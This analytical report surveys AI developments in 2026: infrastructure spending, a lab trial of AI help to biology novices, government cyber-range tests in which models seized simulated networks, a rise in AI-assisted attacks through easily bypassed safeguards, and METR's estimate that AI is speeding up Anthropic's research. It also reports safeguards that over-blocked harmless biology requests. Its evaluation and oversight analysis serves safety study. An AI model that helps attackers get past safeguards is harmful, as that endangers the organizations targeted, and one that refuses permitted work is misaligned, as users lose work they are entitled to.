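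*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an Arete Research estimate that the four largest cloud companies will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate in cash. In testimony to the US Senate, West (2026) cites a higher Morgan Stanley forecast of nearly $3 trillion, of which the companies' own cash would cover only half. These forecasts suggest that without loans or outside investment, the companies would have to cut their spending plans by between a third and a half.

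Halving capital spending would slow the growth of computing power without reversing it. Suppose the industry owns $1.2 trillion of equipment that lasts five years, so it must spend $240 billion a year on replacements. If it spends $800 billion a year, the stock of equipment grows by $560 billion. If spending falls by half to $400 billion, the stock still grows by $160 billion. It would shrink only if spending fell below $240 billion. Even then, computing power might hold steady for a while, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar.

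The cut could also be deeper than the loss of outside money alone would suggest. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026) explains how a long contract with an AI developer raises the value of the company that will supply the computing power, which can then borrow and build more. If investors start to doubt that the developer can pay, the supplier's value falls and it can borrow and build less. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026), Anthropic alone has committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Projects with a lot of debt are especially exposed. At Hyperion, where debt finances 90 percent of the assets, a 10 percent fall in the assets' value would wipe out the owners' stake.

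The damage would be uneven. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could keep investing because they have other profitable businesses. Smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips could not, and Gartner expects more than 80 percent of them to lose their independence even without a general crash. OpenAI is losing money, so it would have to cut costs sharply or find a buyer. Anthropic could last longer because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, but not if it had to honor all its commitments without new revenue. Fewer companies would probably do frontier research.

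Models would keep improving for some time after a collapse, because developers could still train them in existing data centers. The collapse would slow progress more after a year or two, when planned data centers failed to open. Developers short of money might also move chips from research to serving paying customers, which would slow the development of new models while revenue continued to rise. But bankrupt data center owners might sell or rent out their equipment cheaply, and researchers would keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. A collapse in 2027 would therefore be a good reason to expect less capable models in 2029 than current trends suggest, but not to lower estimates of what existing models can do.

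## Dangerous skills in biology and hacking, in tests and in use

If a developer misjudges how much its model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers, people could die. In both fields, test scores have improved ahead of practical results. In biology, a large laboratory trial in 2025 found little practical benefit from models that beat experts on written tests. In hacking, officials reported more AI-assisted attacks within months of the most alarming test scores, although the attackers mostly seem to have used weaker models.

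### A laboratory trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 the best models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. One such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, uses technical questions that experts wrote. A high score shows that a model can answer a specialist's question, but not that a beginner would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or do the lab work by hand.

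To measure how much AI helps in practice, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. All participants first took a four-hour course on using AI, then worked four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts.

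The five tasks represented stages in producing a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions or human help. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
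|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62; P = 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task (model estimate) | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this favorable to AI if AI had no effect. Only the result for regular attenders falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. That result is suggestive at best, because it is one of many comparisons and leaving out people who stopped attending weakens the random assignment.

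The estimate for a typical task comes from a statistical model that combines the evidence from all five tasks. Under this model, the probability that AI helped at all is 85.5 percent, and an effect above 2.6-fold is unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, which is a reason to give it less weight than the main outcome.

AI seems to have helped people more with getting started than with finishing. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of them. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve, so nearly equal completion rates could hide a modest benefit.

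The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones about as often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what careful laboratory work looks like. Heavier AI users were no more successful at growing cells than lighter users.

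Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. METR's programmers, by contrast, still believed after their trial that AI had sped them up, when it had slowed them down. The beginners who had AI in the laboratory may have corrected their expectations because a failed experiment is hard to overlook.

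### What the trial can and cannot rule out

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent virologists within weeks, because 73 of the 77 people with AI failed to complete the core tasks.

The result is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the actual rates were far lower. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, completion would have risen from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, and a trial of this size would have detected the difference only 36 percent of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, the rate would have been about 17 percent, and the trial would still have missed the effect about one time in four.

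Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of beginners would finish without AI and 27 percent with it, or 2.25 times as many. They badly overestimated how many would finish. But that ratio lies within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial does not show that they were wrong about the relative benefit of AI.

The result also can't be extended to people with more training. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which would help explain why trained scientists have worked productively with AI elsewhere. A graduate student in biology might therefore gain more from the same model than a beginner, although an expert needs less help to begin with.

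The laboratory conditions were easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into a complete project, so a beginner working alone would have a harder time with or without AI. But a real group could spend more than eight weeks on the work or recruit someone with experience.

The trial ended in August 2025, and developers have replaced the models it tested several times since. Like other slow trials of fast-changing tools, it was out of date when it was published. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case for the most advanced models. The trial would be worth repeating with late-2026 models and more participants, because newer models may no longer make the same errors with DNA sequences.

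### Where Anthropic placed its models

Developers had to decide on safeguards before such evidence existed. The companies that Bengio and colleagues describe as adding safeguards in 2025 acted on the possibility of harm. The laboratory trial would not have settled whether safeguards were needed, because it could not rule out meaningful help to novices, and neither could the companies' own tests.

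Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes separate thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, "CB-2", if it can do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

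This does not contradict the laboratory trial. Mythos 5.1 appeared a year after the trial ended, and a person with a basic technical background may know more than the trial's beginners did. A trial with novices is also the wrong test for CB-2. Researchers would have to compare a model with leading specialists to find out whether it can replace one, and there are too few of them for a large trial.

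In May 2026 Anthropic also changed how it defines its threshold for novel weapons, so that it would match the danger more closely. The new definition is better, but the change makes it harder to compare models assessed before and after it. In November the company judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below the higher threshold. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

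Anthropic sells the same model in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and hacking, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. This lets the company respond to an uncertain danger without withholding the model from everyone.

The safeguards also block legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that all its safeguards together affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce such errors. It kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology, where answering the wrong person could do the most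 damage.

### What the hacking tests found

A hacker needs to be able to find a flaw in software and write an exploit to take advantage of it. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better at both, and gave it only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later and found much better support for the claim about exploits than for the one about finding flaws.

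Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had judged the two models equal, partly because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, so those benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between them.

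The ability to find flaws was harder to assess because every public benchmark for it had become too easy, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organizations had disclosed. The number was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. This increase is weaker evidence for the new model than it appears, because the organizations were also searching much harder. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. If the organizations searched four times as hard as before, an older model might also have found 3.6 times as many flaws, which would match the May increase.

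Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided a better test because other AI tools had already examined its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools. Curl is an extreme case, since few programs have had so much scrutiny, but the result suggests that older models could already find many of the flaws Mythos Preview found elsewhere.

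Mythos Preview's practical advantage may be in confirming flaws. It can show that a suspected flaw is real by writing an exploit for it, and Epoch AI concludes that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Human checking can limit this work, as code review limits software releases. If a person has to check every report, a tool with fewer false reports saves more time than one that produces more reports.

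The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also measured whether models can carry out whole attacks by asking them to take control of simulated company networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

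By December 2026 the institute had a much harder network, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A successful GPT-6.2 Astra run typically cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

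Here too the test was easier than reality in some ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff watched the network, and a configuration mistake let the models skip a stage of the attack. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the outdated systems that large organizations accumulate. Outdated systems usually make an attacker's work easier, though, so not every difference made the test easier. AISI also thinks better tools or human guidance could improve the models' results.

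### From scores to attacks

For several months, little in the field visibly matched the scores. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Software companies then fixed flaws at a record rate. But on September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

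On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that security professionals had built for authorized testing, and ran it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

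This seems to clash with another report from the same month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote on November 3 that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of newly discovered flaws. The reports could both be right if attackers used AI mainly against old weaknesses, or if the NCSC needed some weeks to recognize a pattern that had begun in September.

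The delay between score and effect depends on which score starts the clock.

| Starting point | Until the rise began (September 2026) | Until the NCSC reported it (November 24, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model first completes one of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks (April 2025) | About 17 months | About 19 months |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview (April 7, 2026) | About 5 months | About 7.5 months |
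| Anthropic releases a model of the same class to the public (June 9, 2026) | About 3 months | About 5.5 months |

The two shorter delays are probably misleading, because many attackers did not need a model as strong as Mythos Preview. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike who said that many attackers used older models whose safeguards were easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the hacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

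If older models were enough, the relevant scores came earlier, and a delay of about a year is more plausible than one of three months. But completing a single expert-level task is much easier than reliably attacking real organizations, so 17 months may be too long. The estimate depends on one rise in attacks that officials dated only to the month, so the next delay may not be similar.

### Other explanations for the rise

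Better models are only one possible cause of the rise. The agency stresses the testing software, which guides a model through an attack, remembers what has failed and tries again. One such program, Artex, received the most attention in November, and hackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October. If new software like this caused the rise, a model released a year earlier could have become dangerous without any change in its score. Tests that give models only simple tools would then underestimate the danger.

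Lower prices could have had the same effect even if the models succeeded no more often. An attacker who pays almost nothing for each attempt can try thousands of organizations and needs only a few that have failed to fix an old flaw.

Some of the rise may also come from closer attention. After the June warning, security staff had good reason to look for signs of AI, and the new tools are easy to detect because they make so much noise on a network. Hackers who used to work by hand may also have switched to AI, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks but not the total. Press accounts of the agency's statement give no counts, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise these two factors explain. They cannot explain all of it if the tools are as fast and cheap as the agency describes, because attackers can then make more attempts with the same effort.

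Defenders may have helped attackers by publishing record numbers of fixes. Publishing a fix reveals that a flaw exists, and many organizations take weeks to install the fix, so attackers have more known flaws to try. The NCSC has said that even state-linked hackers often exploit flaws for which a fix was already available.

The tools and their low cost are the most convincing explanation for the rise, since they fit both the timing and what the agency saw. If so, the rise is evidence that AI is useful to hackers, but weak evidence of how much Mythos Preview or its successors contributed.

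### Why the two fields differ

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Capable users needed for serious harm | Possibly one person or a small group | One for a single break-in, many for a general rise in attacks |
| Physical skill | Essential | None |
| Time until the user knows whether a step worked | Often days or weeks | Often seconds or minutes |
| What outsiders can observe before a disaster | Very little | Smaller attacks, if victims notice and report them |

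AI's average benefit to users is a reasonable guide to the total damage from hacking, where there are thousands of attackers, but it can be almost irrelevant in biology, where one person might be enough to start an epidemic. If AI made one beginner in 1,000 able to produce a dangerous virus, a trial with 77 AI users would include no such person about 93 percent of the time, and its average result would look harmless.

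Biology scores overstate what beginners can do, in large part because laboratory work takes physical skill. A hacking agent carries out its own instructions, but a biology model needs a person to carry them out. In the laboratory trial, participants also had to describe what had gone wrong before the model could help, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Physical skill also spreads more slowly than software, because anyone can copy a good hacking tool, but each new laboratory worker has to learn to keep cells alive.

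Hacking is easier for AI to learn, as well as to do, because success is quick and visible. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official whom Martin quotes, points out that an attacker knows at once whether an exploit works, while a defender often cannot tell whether a precaution has worked. Developers can therefore grade exploits automatically and use the results to train a model. This favors attackers in the short run. It is also a reason to expect hacking scores to translate into practical ability sooner than biology scores.

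Outsiders have this visibility only while attacks are easy to detect. The NCSC warns that future tools may be built for stealth, and the number of known attacks could then fall while the actual number rose. In biology, almost any evidence from real-world use would come too late, so warnings have to rest on tests and trials, and how cautious to be depends on how much harm a missed danger would cause.

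Hong and colleagues note that their results may not apply to models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. If a machine did the pipetting and reported each failure directly to the model, a beginner's clumsiness would matter much less, and written test scores could better predict what that beginner can achieve.

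## AI speeding up AI research inside the laboratories

*When AI Builds AI*, a study from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that AI companies often use a new model in their own research before releasing it. If the model makes that research faster, a better model arrives sooner and can speed up the research again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* weighs this feedback loop against diminishing returns. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further one takes more work.

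AI could speed up AI research for some time before the wider economy showed any sign of it. AI developers employ so few people that national productivity figures would hardly change even if their research became ten times faster, and revenue would rise only once the resulting models were on sale. The early evidence is therefore mostly in the companies' internal records. CSET found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress will accelerate or level off. It warned that more data might not settle the question, because people with different assumptions about how research works can interpret the same data differently.

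### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at such records is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the project. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and analyzed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. It adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

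The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast it had grown in two periods:

acceleration = yearly growth since October 2025 ÷ yearly growth from March 2024 to October 2025

The result was 1.9, or almost two years of earlier progress in a single year.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
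|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

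The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), argues that the released models alone would fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. Because the jump happens only once, the lasting acceleration would be about a third smaller on this reading.

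The index covers well-specified tasks with clear right answers. METR is unsure how closely progress on these tasks tracks real-world ability, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly too easy for its models. Research also includes work without clear right answers, such as designing AI evaluations, which models did poorly at in METR's November tests.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

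METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, so most of the effect must come from helping human researchers.

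Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80 percent, but outsiders have proposed other explanations. The blogger nostalgebraist offers one in a response to METR's findings, posted on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply adopted the same training method later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports this reading of the earlier speedup, since three of its four measures showed an acceleration that reasoning models seemed to drive.

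METR partly agrees, because it thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The dispute is over what has kept the pace high since then. A new training method should raise the pace once, while AI help that grows with each model should keep raising it, unless diminishing returns cancel the effect. One year of noisy scores is not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

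Another possible cause is computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

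pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

If AI triples a company's effective labor and the company also triples its computing power, progress becomes three times as fast. Labor accounts for 55 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. If METR's 80 percent includes both effects, AI's direct share falls to about 44 percent (0.8 × 0.55), which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that that share is below half.

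The acceleration is just as large in this case, and AI would still be the indirect cause if it was the reason for using more computing power. The difference matters more for policy, because governments could slow the feedback loop by limiting computing power for research. It also affects forecasts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's result as evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold research back, since extra labor has already doubled the pace. If extra computing power accounted for nearly half of the speedup, the result is weaker evidence against those claims. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

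### Public and private evidence

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgment.

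METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows that the public version left out useful detail from the private one. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. It thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2", which could also describe an acceleration of 1.2.

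Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed this threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

In May, METR (2026) had also criticized the February edition of the risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion. It found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

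### An estimate from the amount of code

Outsiders can also make estimates from the figures that companies publish. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate "researcher uplift". An uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as doubling the speed at which researchers do everything, from thinking to writing.

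Kwa begins with a standard production function, in which research output Y depends on the amount of code C and the amount of all other work O:

Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies the code by M and does nothing for the other work, uplift is

U = M^β

Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time, which gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The estimate would be higher if AI also helped with other work.

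This version sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, at 1. Kwa also lets σ take other values, as in Demirer and colleagues' model of software releases. Let g be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, then

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

M is known to be 8, so Kwa can choose a value of σ and solve for g and U.

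| σ | Coding speed per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend less time on it, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much, which frees many hours for the other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code.

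Demirer and colleagues estimated σ at only 0.25 for the steps from code to software release. If σ were that low at Anthropic, its researchers would be coding more than 100 times as fast and spending almost no time on it, which Kwa considers implausible. Either other work limits AI research less than review and testing limit software releases, or much of Anthropic's extra code is worth less than its older code.

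### Why METR's researchers disagree about the code

Kwa's result depends heavily on β and on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. He sets β to 0.5 for simplicity but is very unsure of it. If β were a third, meaning that coding took a third of researchers' time before AI, eight times as much code would give an uplift of exactly 2.

AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers with usable data wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. Nate Rush, another METR researcher, thinks the discount could be larger. In his example, AI code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of it has very little value, so the real increase is about 2.7-fold. The table applies U = M^β to all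 three figures (8, 4.4 and 2.7).

| Share of time spent coding before AI (β) | 8 times as much useful code | 4.4 times | 2.7 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| One half | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Two thirds | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, or to between 1.8 and 2.1 with the 1.83-fold correction for longer code. His central estimate is about 2.5.

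Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 for a single researcher is plausible. He objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one measure, and he is less sure than Kwa that the measure counts the right people. Anthropic divides the amount of code by the number of people who contributed code in the past year, so the average could shift if people outside research started coding or occasional contributors stopped.

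Kwa's best reply is that AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, so a switch from human to wordier AI code cannot explain most of the later growth. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Some of the extra code may still have little value. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build tools they would never have written by hand, such as a program that draws the connections between a project's tasks. Researchers may also write more code because they enjoy doing it with AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Kwa's piece reported being able to test more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

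The count is good evidence that AI helps Anthropic's researchers considerably. Whether AI more than doubles their speed depends on how much of the code is useful. Anthropic could check this by having its engineers rate a random sample of the code.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

An uplift of 2.8 for researchers makes AI progress less than 2.8 times as fast, because experiments still need computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula, if computing power stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was still well short of doubling its overall progress.

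Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's estimate and gets a much higher figure. She separates progress into better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute half. If the growth of computing power stays the same, the pace doubles only when algorithms improve three times as fast:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

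Because METR's estimate is uncertain, Cotra assumes that algorithms are improving two to three times faster. She also assumes that labor and experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms, which makes the speed-up in labor the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or between 4 and 9 times. Months of faster progress have also used up easy improvements sooner, so she raises her rough estimate of the labor speed-up to 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

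The agreement between the estimates of 10 and 12 is weak confirmation. METR's programmers could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower, and Cotra's figure depends on assumptions she describes as very uncertain. If Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring and Cotra's 10 for the autumn were both right, researcher uplift would have quadrupled in about half a year. Stronger models and help with tasks other than coding could explain some of that increase, but at least one estimate is probably far off.

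### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's policy defines two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. The first is for a model to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which no model seems close to doing. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, relative to both the fastest sustained progress without much AI help and the progress Anthropic would otherwise expect. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must be likely.

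Zinner traces how the company's position changed as it prepared to sell shares to the public:

| Date (2026) | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August | The public risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | The company may not recognize a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| November 2 | It has failed to recognize one in time before, and may "imminently meet" the threshold |
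| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| November 10 | The company has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two positions are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about Anthropic's research as a whole. A few days earlier, Cotra had gone further and thought, based on METR's findings, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress.

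It is sensible to base precautions on expected progress because observations come late. Anthropic says that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark trend reflects research that is already finished, and if the pace has doubled, a company that waits a year to confirm it will have made two years' worth of progress by then. Even after a year, METR's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show whether the July figure of 1.97 was really above or below 2.

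Forecasts have a different weakness, because they depend on the forecasters' judgment. They can also be too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Outside evaluators can at least examine and dispute observed results, as METR did with the August report.

A false alarm would have relatively minor consequences for Anthropic under its current policy. The planned response includes recording all critical development work, using AI to look for dangerous behavior by employees or AI systems, and testing safeguards more thoroughly. More demanding measures are only recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. In its November 10 filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

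It is hard to say whether Anthropic would rather overstate or understate how much AI speeds up its research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors. Investors who believe in that plan would welcome evidence of acceleration, but the same evidence makes regulation more likely. A company can also be sued for leaving a known risk out of its prospectus. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

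METR is more independent because it is funded by donations, but it needs the companies' cooperation. It acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety research and making models more capable.

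The November 10 filing does not specify which future models it refers to, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when, so outsiders will not be able to tell later whether the forecast was right. Anthropic could make the forecast testable without revealing its methods by publishing the pace it expects and a date.

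## Which signal a warning system should believe

Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research because of models it had yet to build. The NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted hacking about two months after the rise began. The first warning came from a forecast and the second from attacks on real organizations. Designers of a warning system must decide which kind of evidence to act on. Some researchers would rely on tests of what models can do, because test results arrive first. Others would rely on field results, because harm happens in the field. A third view is that the right signal depends on the danger.

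### The case for capability tests

The best argument for relying on tests is that they leave time to prepare. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments will need years to build institutions that can govern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and that they will start too late if they wait until such AI exists. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, similarly rejects the idea that society should wait until risks are immediate before preparing for them. It also disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly.

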